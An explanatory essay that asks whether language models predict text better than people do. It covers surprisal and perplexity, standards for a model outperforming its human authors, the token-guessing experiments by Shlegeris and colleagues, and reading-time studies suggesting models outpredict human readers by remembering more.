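# Language models as superhuman text predictors and aggregators of knowledge: can a character they write exceed every human author?

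## What is next-token prediction, and what would it mean for a character to exceed its authors?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, including books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. At each point in the text, the training procedure checks how much probability the model gave to what the writer actually wrote next, then adjusts the network to make the writer's choice slightly more likely. The best-known chatbots were all first trained this way.

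This procedure rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it is right. There are two reasons to doubt that this limits the model to the ability of its authors (the people whose writing is in the training data). First, models predict human text better than humans do. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* found people consistently worse at it than relatively small models, and Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models have moved well beyond human readers. Second, the training text comes from millions of authors, who together know far more subjects than any one of them has studied. Whether any of this lets a model give better answers than its best author could depends on what "predict" and "better" mean, and on whose answers one is grading.

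### Scoring a prediction

Models work on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Take the unfinished sentence "She poured the tea into the", and suppose for simplicity that only four tokens can follow. (A real model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of many thousands.)

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 1/2 | 1 bit |
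| mug | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| pot | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| sink | 1/8 | 3 bits |

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) defines surprisal as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Halving the probability adds one bit. The loss is the average surprisal over a text, and training lowers it. If a model gives four possible next words probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and the writer's next word is "mug", which had a probability of ¼, the surprisal is 2 bits. If the four words appear at those rates over many such sentences, the loss is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits.

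Perplexity converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. With the loss in bits, perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss, here 2^1.75, or about 3.4. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four words would have a loss of 2 bits and a perplexity of exactly 4, so this model's knowledge of tea-drinking lowers its perplexity by about 0.6.

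A cruder measure is top-1 accuracy, which is how often the token the model rates most likely is the one that came next. In the example it is 50%. Suppose another model puts 97% on "cup" and 1% on each of the others. Its top-1 accuracy is still 50%, since "cup" is still right half the time, but its loss rises to 3.3 bits and its perplexity to about 10, far worse than if it had spread the probability evenly. Because misplaced confidence raises perplexity without changing top-1 accuracy, a comparison between people and models can come out differently on the two measures.

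Greene points out that a token's surprisal in bits is also the smallest number of bits in which anyone with the model could store that token and recover it exactly, so a better predictor is a better compressor of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this equivalence as central to the field. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness the results of training a compressor, or predictor, on a very large corpus.

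Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity figures shift with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model needs 40 bits to encode a sentence and the tokenizer cuts it into 20 tokens, that is 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. If another tokenizer cuts it into 16 longer tokens, the same 40 bits give a perplexity of 5.7, though the model has predicted the sentence equally well. Comparisons within one family of models, on one fixed text, are safer, and on that basis prediction is still improving quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 OpenAI models scored on company code that OpenAI had kept out of training. They found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen at about 0.156 a year since February 2026, against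 0.022 a year before. The result covers only code, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

### From probabilities to text

So far the model has only assigned probabilities to the tokens in sentences people have already written. To write new text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats.

Temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, "cup" comes out half the time, as the model predicts. At T = 0.5 it comes out 73% of the time, and at T = 0.1 about 99.9%. At T = 2 its share drops to 37%, and "sink" comes out more often. Low-temperature text is no longer a fair sample of what the authors would have written, because a word that only half of them would choose appears nearly every time.

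During training, a model predicts each token from text people wrote, but when it generates text, more and more of what comes before each token is its own writing. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) mentions this as a familiar weakness of learning by imitation, because an early mistake leads the text into situations the training data never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. So a model that predicts text better than any human doesn't necessarily write better essays.

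We also can't tell from the training target what happens inside the network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay, compares next-token prediction to natural selection. Selection for reproduction produced human brains, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, the most reliable way to predict the word after "three plus three is" may be to add. The essay also cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents the position in the line as a point on a helix in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating the helix. Even on this task, which is purely next-token prediction, Claude does something much more complex than looking up which token tends to follow which.

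### The model and the character

A model that has had only this training is called a base model. If it is given the first half of a news report, it writes the rest, but it may continue a question with either an answer or more questions like it. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example dialogues, people's ratings of its replies, or success at tasks.

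Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model must learn to represent many characters to predict text accurately. A character is the speaker or writer whose words the model is producing at that moment. In one example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story, a model must in some way represent what each of them knows and wants. The same is true of a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a forum. On this account, the helpful assistant in a chatbot is another character. Developers once made rudimentary assistants without post-training by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's question and letting the base model continue the pattern.

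Marks and colleagues credit this idea to several earlier writers, including janus, the pseudonymous author who proposed calling language models "simulators" in September 2022. The analogy is with the laws of physics, which govern how a person taking an exam moves the pen but aren't blamed for a wrong answer. A language model likewise governs how a text unfolds, while the knowledge and aims in the text belong to the character speaking. Another essay on Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a model that can supply the words of Darth Vader or of a courteous assistant, neither of which is the model's real voice.

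A prediction score measures the model, but a test score measures the character the model is writing in that context. The essay repeats an anecdote from janus about a user who asked a model a question and got a foolish reply, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The same model wrote both replies, but as different characters. An excellent predictor should misspell words when it continues a poor speller's essay. A character's poor work is therefore weak evidence about what the model could produce, and a high prediction score doesn't show that the character a user is talking to is capable.

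It is less certain how far the picture applies after post-training. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly refines a single character, but they are unsure whether that character accounts for everything an assistant does.

Post-training complicates the question further, because it need not be imitation. Cunningham distinguishes kinds of training by their target. Fine-tuning on answers that paid workers wrote is still imitation, only of a narrower and perhaps less expert group. Training on people's ratings differs because people can recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Training on success at a task uses no human example at all, as when a program learns chess by playing itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the corresponding point about measurement in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He notes that pretraining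 loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. So when a present-day assistant outdoes the experts, imitation may not be the reason.

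### Four meanings of "better than the authors"

Cunningham sets out four standards that an imitator might meet. Each compares the model's average squared error over a set of questions with a human benchmark. In the table, a is the correct answer to a question, âᵢ is the answer given by person i of m, and E is the average over the questions.

| Standard | The model's error is no larger than | In symbols |
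|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's separate errors | (1/m) Σ E[(a − âᵢ)²] |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | E[(a − (1/m) Σ âᵢ)²] |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each separate question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] |

The difference between strong and super-strong is most of what matters here. For example, a hydrologist and an entomologist might each answer two questions, one about the depth of a lake (40 metres) and one about how long a beetle's eggs take to hatch (20 days).

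| | Lake depth (true: 40) | Hatching time (true: 20) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | 41 | 27 | 25 |
| Entomologist | 49 | 21 | 41 |
| Their averaged answer | 45 | 24 | 20.5 |
| The better of the two on each question | 41 | 21 | 1 |
| Model | 44 | 23 | 12.5 |

The model's error of 12.5 is lower than either person's and half the hydrologist's, so it meets the strong standard. It also meets the weak standard (33, the mean of 25 and 41) and the medium one (20.5). But it falls far short of the super-strong standard, which has an error of 1, and so do both people. The hydrologist is still better than the model on lakes, and the entomologist is better on beetles. The model meets the strong standard because that standard counts each person's errors on both subjects, while the super-strong standard uses the right specialist for each subject.

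The result under the strong standard also depends on which questions are on the test. Without the beetle question, the best single person is the hydrologist, with an error of 1 against the model's 16. On a test of one question, the strong and super-strong standards are the same. Anyone who reports that a model outperforms the best human has therefore also chosen how many fields to combine, and the more fields they combine, the worse any single person will look.

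The four benchmarks have no strict order of difficulty. Cunningham notes that medium and strong can come in either order. In the table the averaged answer beats the best person, but if the entomologist had guessed 69 metres for the lake, the averaged answer's error would rise to 120.5, much worse than the hydrologist's. Averaging can even beat the super-strong benchmark, which Cunningham does not mention. For example, guesses of 36 and 44 metres average to the lake's true depth of 40, though each is off by 4. This gets rarer as the crowd grows, because adding a person can lower the super-strong benchmark's error but never raise it. Some of that improvement is luck, since among a million guesses at a lake's depth, someone's will be right. Taken literally, the benchmark uses whichever guess turns out to be closest once the answer is known. For a model with millions of authors, it is more sensible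 to compare it with the best specialist in each subject, who could have been named beforehand.

Cunningham thinks imitation can clearly meet the weak, medium and strong standards by reducing noise and combining expertise, and finds the super-strong standard the interesting case. For some tasks, the super-strong standard is impossible to meet by definition. For example, if a sentence means whatever competent readers take it to mean, no model can understand it better than all of them.

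When answers are either right or wrong, the super-strong benchmark is the share of questions that every person gets wrong. A character can match it by choosing the right specialist for each question. To beat it, the character has to correctly answer at least one question that all of its authors would have missed.

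## Do people or language models predict the next token better?

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a guessing game to measure how well people predict text. Players saw part of an English text and guessed the next letter, trying again until they got it right. The fewer tries they needed, the less new information each letter carried. Shannon estimated from the tallies that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

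Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan converted this range to tokens in an online forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. Tokens in their text averaged 4.5 characters, so Shannon's range becomes 2.7 to 5.9 bits per token, or a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60. Shannon's range comes from only two people, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, guessing text from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Matthew Barnett commented on the post that Shannon wanted to know how well an ideal predictor could do and used people only as stand-ins for one.

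Shannon's game also doesn't record how confident a player was in each guess, only the order of the guesses. Thomas Cover and Roger King fixed this in 1978 by having players bet a share of their money on each possible next letter. If a player's bets match the true probabilities, the rate at which their money grows shows how predictable the text is. According to Barnett, this method gave a higher entropy estimate than Shannon's on the same text.

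Neither game compared people with a machine. The forum post grew into a paper with Euan McLean, *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, which reviews the few studies that did. In a 1997 study by Owens and colleagues, eight people guessed missing words correctly 26% of the time, but they could see the words after the gap as well as those before it. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) came closer to next-token prediction, using the transcript of a podcast. The pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But one podcast is a narrow sample of English.

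### The claim that human perplexity is 12

Another estimate was much more favorable to people. In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. The two numbers come from different collections of text, but Shlegeris and colleagues consider this a small problem because GPT-2 does only slightly worse on one than on the other. They object mainly to where the human figure of 12 came from.

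The estimate that humans have a perplexity of 12 comes from Shen and colleagues (2017), who based it on ratings of sentences rather than on people's predictions. They asked people to rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human), and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a quality score. They fitted a cubic curve relating language models' quality scores to their perplexities, then extended it to the quality score of human writing and read off the perplexity. Their best model was a small network of an older design, so human writing lay far outside the range of their data, where a cubic curve is unreliable. The method also assumes that whatever writes as well as a person predicts as well as a person. GPT-2 violates that assumption because it predicts better than people but writes less coherently.

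OpenAI gave an even lower human perplexity, between 1 and 2, for a test called LAMBADA, on which GPT-3 scored 3. OpenAI cited no source, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the figure was an educated guess. LAMBADA only tests prediction of single words that depend on the wider context, so even a correct figure would be weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary text.

### Guessing the likeliest token

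For their first experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues built a website where each player worked through a random passage of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The player entered the token they thought most likely to come next, saw the real one, and then guessed the one after that. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in all.

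| Predictor | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 60 players | 29% |
| The 38 players with at least 50 guesses | 30% |
| The 7 players with over 500 guesses | 26% to 32% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 56% |

Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, usually predict better. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model, has only 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, but it was still more accurate than every player.

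The results differ somewhat between versions. In the forum post, GPT-3 scored 49% rather than 56%, and one player, who made only 70 guesses, beat the smallest model. Neither difference comes close to eliminating the gap between people and models.

A reader who tried the game commented on the post that they had guessed "deserved" where the writer had "earned", and "drive" where the writer had "dedication". Anyone who makes these guesses has understood the sentence, but the guesses count as errors under top-1 accuracy.

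Practice barely helped. The seven players with over 500 guesses had spent roughly five hours on the game and scored 26, 26, 27, 28, 31, 31 and 32%. Some were Redwood staff and advisers who, according to the post, were probably trying hard, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain these scores.

### Estimating human perplexity

Comparing people with models on perplexity requires knowing the probability a person gives to the actual next token. A model outputs a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, but no person can do that in a reasonable time. Asking people how likely they would have found the actual token doesn't work either, because the question reveals the token.

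People can, however, compare two candidates. In the second experiment, each round showed the opening of a web page, up to 120 tokens long, and two possible next tokens. One was real and the other came from GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters. The player estimated the probability that a given candidate was real, choosing from eleven values between 99% and 1%. Of the 54 participants, 19 finished a set of 40 questions and 11 finished a set of 80. These completed sets account for all 1,640 comparisons, which cover 120 contexts.

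Write h(x) for the probability a person gives to token x in some context, and y for the token that came next. The aim is to find h(y). A player who thinks x is twice as likely as y has a ratio h(x)/h(y) of 2. Since a person's probabilities for all tokens add up to 1, the ratios for all tokens add up to 1/h(y):

Σₓ h(x)/h(y) = 1/h(y)

So if someone collected all the ratios, they could add them up and take the reciprocal to get h(y). Say the real next word after "She poured the tea into the" is "mug". If a person gives "cup" ½, "mug" ¼, and "pot" and "sink" ⅛ each, the ratios to "mug" are 2, 1, ½ and ½. They add up to 4, and the reciprocal is ¼, which is the probability the person gave to "mug".

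With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions for every token of text. But most of the sum comes from a few likely candidates, so Shlegeris and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled candidates from GPT-2-small and divided each ratio by g(x), the probability of sampling x. Without this division, likelier candidates would count too heavily because they are sampled more often. The average over many samples is again 1/h(y).

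They then multiplied by g(y), the model's probability for the real token:

g(y)/h(y) = average over proposed x of [g(y)/g(x)] · [h(x)/h(y)]

The logarithm of this average is the person's surprisal minus the model's on the same token. Some tokens are hard for any predictor, so with only 120 contexts a person's loss depends heavily on which contexts come up. The difference between the person's loss and the model's depends less on the contexts. If the person and the model agree exactly, every term is 1 and the difference is zero.

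Suppose that GPT-2-small gives "cup" and "mug" 0.4 each, and "pot" and "sink" 0.1 each:

| Candidate x | h(x) | h(x)/h(mug) | g(x) | [g(mug)/g(x)] · [h(x)/h(mug)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1/2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| mug | 1/4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| pot | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| sink | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The model proposes "mug" 40% of the time and one of the others 60% of the time, so the last column averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. Since log₂ 1.6 is 0.68, the person did 0.68 bits worse than the model on this token. The model's surprisal was −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32 bits, and adding the two gives 2 bits, the correct surprisal for a word to which the person gave a probability of ¼. The human loss is the average difference over all 120 contexts plus the model's known loss, and human perplexity is calculated from it.

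### Why the game needed an unusual scoring rule

Players knew that one candidate came from a language model, and a sensible player would use that knowledge. Suppose a player thinks "cup" is twice as likely as "mug" and believes the model assigns the same probabilities. Then "cup" is twice as likely to be the real word, but also twice as likely to be the fake. These cancel, so the player's best answer is 50%. The same happens in every round, so the ratios can't be inferred from the answers.

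Shlegeris and colleagues therefore changed what players earned. A player who gives x a probability of p earns g(x)·log₂ p if x is real, and g(y)·log₂(1 − p) if y is real. From the player's point of view, the chance that x is real and y is the fake is proportional to h(x)·g(y), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(y)·g(x). The expected score is therefore proportional to

h(x)g(y)·g(x) log₂ p + h(y)g(x)·g(y) log₂(1 − p) = g(x)g(y)·[h(x) log₂ p + h(y) log₂(1 − p)]

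The model's probabilities now multiply both terms equally, so the best answer no longer depends on what the player believes them to be. The score is highest at p = h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)). For "cup" against "mug" that is ⅔, and p/(1 − p) gives back the ratio of 2. The website also added a constant to the scores so that an answer of 50% always earned zero. Players were told to imagine that the fake had come at random from all the other tokens.

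### The result

People had a higher perplexity than the language models. Shlegeris and colleagues say they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely, but have reasonable evidence that it is high. The forum post says the estimate is inconsistent with Shannon's range of 7 to 60 and gives reasons it might be too high, which implies that it was above 60. The paper describes the gap as much larger than half a bit per token, and a gap of half a bit would already make human perplexity 1.4 times that of the models.

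One known error in the method makes people look better than they are. Occasionally GPT-2-small generates a token to which the person assigns a much higher probability than the model does, and that one term can dominate the average. With only about ten comparisons per context, most averages miss these rare terms and come out too low. Shlegeris and colleagues tested the method on two language models whose true loss they could calculate. With about 40 comparisons per context, it understated the loss by up to half a bit.

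Other errors could make people look worse. The derivation assumes that all players have the same probabilities in a given context, which the forum post calls dubious. Because it averages everyone's answers, a few reckless players could raise the estimate of human perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues checked this by recalculating the result 100 times, leaving out a random half of the players each time. Human perplexity stayed above the models', so a handful of bad players can't explain the result.

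### Unfamiliar tokens and poor calibration

The players had not studied how GPT-2 splits text into tokens, so even someone who was sure which surname came next still had to guess its first fragment. The website rejected entries that weren't tokens, which only partly solved the problem. When Shlegeris and colleagues rescored the first experiment on whole words only, which make up 62% of the tokens, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

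Roger, who ran this analysis at the request of the paper's reviewers, later wrote under the forum post that tokenization was a big reason for people's low scores. The paper draws a weaker conclusion, because the whole-word filter also removes many rare names, and models are much better than people at estimating how common each name is. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the filter dropped tokens on which models have a real advantage.

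In the second experiment the players saw both candidates, so they never had to come up with a token. The real token was a whole word in 84 of the 120 contexts, and the conclusion was the same when only these were analyzed.

That experiment has a different weakness because it depends on people giving well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose a context has ten comparisons, the reference model rates all the candidates equally likely, and the players answer 50% in nine of them. In the tenth, a player favours the fake. If the player chooses 90%, the ratio is 9, the ten terms average 1.8, and the estimated human loss on that token is 0.85 bits above the model's. If the player chooses 99%, the ratio is 99, the average is 10.8, and the difference is 3.4 bits. Moving one step up the confidence scale quadruples the estimated difference, even though the player made the same wrong choice.

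One commenter on the forum post scored 747 points on the 40-question set, close to GPT-2-small's 755 and well above the −55 of a tiny two-layer model. This player found it fairly easy to see which token was more likely, but lost the most points by failing to tell 90% cases from 99% ones. Another commenter scored 175, while the two-layer model scored 921. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that their human estimate is probably too high, in part because people are bad at stating probabilities.

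They have no correction for this, but people also lost in the first experiment, where they gave no probabilities, which partly answers the objection. Unfamiliar tokens hurt players mainly in the first experiment, and poor calibration hurt them only in the second, so neither problem explains both results.

### Eleven options and familiar web pages

Players could choose only 1%, 99% or a multiple of 10% in between, while a model can output any probability. To make the comparison fairer, Shlegeris and colleagues also scored the models after rounding their answers to the nearest of these eleven options. They then rounded both the players' and the models' answers more coarsely, to five options and then three. This raised the models' perplexity significantly but barely changed the players'. The players' answers evidently contained little fine detail to lose, so more options would probably not have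 helped them much.

The models might also have had an unfair advantage if they had seen the test pages during training. Shlegeris and colleagues could check this for GPT-Neo-125M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-J, because those three were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They scored each model on about a thousand random passages from the part of the Pile used in training and from the part held back from training.

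| Model | Accuracy, held-back text | Accuracy, training text | Perplexity, held-back text | Perplexity, training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.3% | 48.1% | 29.3 | 22.8 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.7% | 54.5% | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 58.0% | 57.9% | 12.5 | 9.6 |

Accuracy is practically the same on the training text and the held-back text, so memorised pages can't explain the first experiment's result. The perplexity results are a little less clear. All three models did better on the training text by about 0.4 to 0.5 bits per token, but the margins of error on the held-back text are wide enough to cover the difference.

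The second experiment used GPT-2, whose training data OpenAI has not released. OpenWebText is an attempt to recreate that data, so the two probably overlap. Shlegeris and colleagues argue that GPT-2's perplexity in their test can't be far from its true value, because it is close to the table's figures for held-back text. Even if the overlap gave GPT-2 an advantage of half a bit, that would be smaller than the gap they found between models and people.

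The review made the paper's claims more cautious. In the 2022 version of *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, people did worse than even the two-layer model at comparing tokens. The 2024 version compares people with GPT-2-small instead, and acknowledges that some people might beat GPT-2-small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice. Roger now considers the original results slightly overstated, but he remains confident that people do much worse than the smallest base models anyone uses to write text, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters.

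### Was the contest fair?

Some readers of the forum post thought that no refinement of the game could make it fair. One pointed out that a Go program counts as superhuman because it beats the best players from a large population, who have trained for years. The token guessers had practiced for a few hours at most. Another commenter suggested plotting players' scores against the logarithm of their practice time and extrapolating. Five hours without visible improvement is some evidence against rapid learning, but it doesn't show how well a professional token guesser would do after a thousand hours. One reply guessed that the best trained humans would still lose to GPT-3, though perhaps not to GPT-2.

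A commenter named Jacob argued that the game doesn't measure human prediction. A model outputs probabilities directly, while a person has to read a screen, deliberate, and turn a vague feeling into a word or a percentage. The language areas of the brain might predict words very well without the person being able to report those predictions. Jacob's evidence was that people were better than the models of the day at reading, writing and mathematics. If these skills grow out of prediction, the brain must be good at predicting.

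This argument is less convincing now because it relied on the weakness of 2022's models. There was also a good reply to it at the time. A brain could be much better than GPT-3 at predicting what matters in life, such as what a speaker means or what mood they are in, and much worse at predicting which of several equivalent phrasings the speaker will use. Perplexity depends heavily on predicting phrasing, so such a brain would score worse than GPT-3 even though it understood more.

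Jacob roughly estimated that people surpass language models after the equivalent of less than a billion tokens of experience, while the models learn from far more text than anyone could read. Another commenter, Jay, agreed but thought this was beside the point. Jay's example was a calculator, which would do badly in an arithmetic contest if it had to read the sums off a page. People rely on calculators anyway, because nobody uses them that way.

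Each of them is right about a different question. The experiments don't show that models learn language more efficiently than people, and models probably learn it much less efficiently. But a test of whether a trained model's predictions draw on more than any one reader knows should include the model's extra reading.

Barnett had a different complaint, about calling these models superhuman at "language modelling". If a robot learns tennis by imitating players, most people would say it reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, whether or not it can predict an expert's next muscle movement. Barnett proposed asking instead whether judges can tell long generated texts from human ones. A commenter named Rohin answered that this tests writing rather than prediction. The surprisal of a long passage is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so a model that beats people token by token also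 beats them at predicting whole articles that someone else wrote. Barnett's test may well be more useful, but people can still write better than a model that predicts text better than they do.

### Newer models and human guesses

All the models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and most are tiny by today's standards. Later models predict text better, and there is no reason to think people have improved. The most similar recent studies measure how closely a model's probabilities resemble human guesses, rather than whether people or models predict better.

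Many studies of next-word prediction use the cloze task, in which people complete a sentence such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it. Jacobs and McCarthy (2020), in *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, compared three models with human guesses and found a close correspondence overall. But the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words such as nouns and verbs. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) makes the same comparison with Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share training data, to see whether larger models better capture the variety in people's answers.

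*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and Pythia correlate more strongly with human guesses than RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words, but that models with similar correlations can still differ in important ways from people and from one another.

These studies treat people's guesses in the cloze task as the right answer, so a model can at best equal people. The guessing games instead check each guess against what the writer wrote. A model that copied people's guesses perfectly would also copy their mistakes, so a model has to depart from those guesses somewhere to predict text better than people do.

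Reading times suggest that newer models predict the next word better than people do. People tend to slow down at words they find hard to predict, so researchers can use a model's surprisal at each word to predict how long readers will spend on it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that models that predict text more accurately also predict reading times better, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, further gains in accuracy make the reading-time predictions worse. Oh and Linzen attribute this decline to current models' ability to predict words that human readers find unpredictable.

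This evidence is indirect because the studies examine how people read and don't have them compete with a model at guessing. But it avoids two of the main objections to the games, since readers don't have to state a probability or know what a token is, and they have had a lifetime of practice. The 2025 paper suggests that models may have surpassed people at prediction because they remember far more than a person does, both from their training and from the text in front of them.

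## Why do models predict text better than people?

If models predict text better than people because they remember more, their advantage should be largest at words that depend on a fact or on the exact wording of an earlier passage. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen argue for this explanation in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, relying mostly on evidence from reading times.

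### How reading times measure expectations

Researchers measure reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a device records how long the reader's eyes rest on each word.

Long words take longer to read even when they are predictable, so researchers start with a statistical model that predicts reading times from simple properties, such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then add each word's surprisal under a language model and measure how much the predictions improve. This improvement is the language model's fit to readers. A good fit means the language model gives low probability to many of the words that slow people down.

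Oh and Linzen use two datasets. The Natural Stories Corpus contains self-paced reading times from 181 people, who read ten English texts with about 10,000 words. The Dundee Corpus contains eye-tracking data from ten people, who read 67 newspaper editorials with about 51,000 words. For each dataset, Oh and Linzen plot fit against accuracy at predicting the next word. Each point is one Pythia model of a given size after a given amount of training. In both graphs, fit declines among the most accurate models.

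### When better predictors began to fit readers worse

Until about 2021, most studies found that the language models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Studies of larger models later found the opposite. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit…?* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Within each family, the fit got worse with every increase in size.

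A few months later, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found where in training the trend reverses. They used eight Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, whose developers had saved copies throughout training. Most of the models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through. At that point, model size made no difference to how well they predicted reading times. By the end of training, predictions got worse as model size increased.

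A worse fit to reading times shows that models and readers expect different words, but not which of them predicts better. In the 2022 study, reading times calculated from the models' surprisal were too short for nouns, adjectives and names, and the error grew with model size. People slowed down at words to which the larger models gave high probability. Since those models also predicted the text more accurately than the smaller ones, they were probably predicting words that readers could not.

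But models don't fit readers best at the point where they overtake people. GPT-Neo-125M fitted readers better than any larger model in its family, even though it was already more accurate than every player in the guessing game.

The reversal does not appear in every text, either. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on eye-tracking data from three kinds of text. The table shows how well three of these models fit total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. Higher numbers mean a better fit, but they are comparable only within a row.

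| Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

For the novel, the largest model fitted best. Fiction may depend less on outside facts, which would be consistent with the memory explanation, but the study includes only one novel, so Zhu and colleagues can't separate the effect of genre from the other differences between the datasets. They note that earlier work found the reversal in models whose training data excluded the test texts, so it isn't just a result of models having seen those texts.

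### Remembering the training text

An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, according to Oh and Linzen. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many. Much of the text that models train on is factual, including Wikipedia, and models can memorise some passages after training on them only a few times. Researchers have extracted long passages from models word for word.

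Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A reader who doesn't know the answer can still expect the name of an American city, and might give "Tupelo" a probability of 0.5%. A model that has learned the fact might give it 90%. The reader's surprisal would be 7.6 bits and the model's 0.15. If the two predict every other word of a twenty-word sentence equally well, the reader's average surprisal is still almost 0.4 bits per word higher.

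In one passage about astronomy, the next word was the surname "Carrington". Llama 3 gave the highest probabilities to astronomers' names, including Carrington. The 41 people who had completed the same sentence mostly gave other answers.

Oh and Linzen suspect the same applies to wording. Models are trained on idioms from many dialects and kinds of writing, as well as famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which few people know by heart. Memory for ordinary phrasing could also help explain why small models beat people at guessing tokens. A network with 125 million parameters can store far fewer facts than Llama 3, but it can learn which of several equivalent phrases writers use most often.

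Three findings support this part of the explanation. First, the largest errors fall on names and other content words. Oh and Linzen acknowledge that this is only a correlation, because nobody asked the readers which names they knew. They propose an experiment that would pair reading times with a questionnaire about the facts in each sentence.

The second is that models trained on less data fit better. Researchers did vary the training here, but a model after two billion tokens of training differs from the finished one in many ways besides having learned fewer facts.

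The most direct evidence comes from a study by Škrjanec and Demberg, which Oh and Linzen cite. Training models on some specialist text, such as biology and physics textbooks, made them fit expert readers in those fields better, but training them on too much made the fit worse again. This suggests that the models ended up remembering more of the subject than the experts do.

### Remembering the text being read

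Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of network that builds its representation of each word from a weighted average of the representations of earlier words. Those representations don't fade with distance, so the model can use any earlier word in its context window, which can hold tens of thousands or even millions of words. If a shopping list mentioned onions thousands of words ago, the model can still retrieve "onions" when the list comes up again.

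The difference is clearest when a text repeats a passage. Models assign probabilities close to 1 to the words of the second copy. In one experiment, people predicted the repeated words much less accurately. In another, people read the passage faster the second time, but not as fast as they would have if they had remembered it verbatim.

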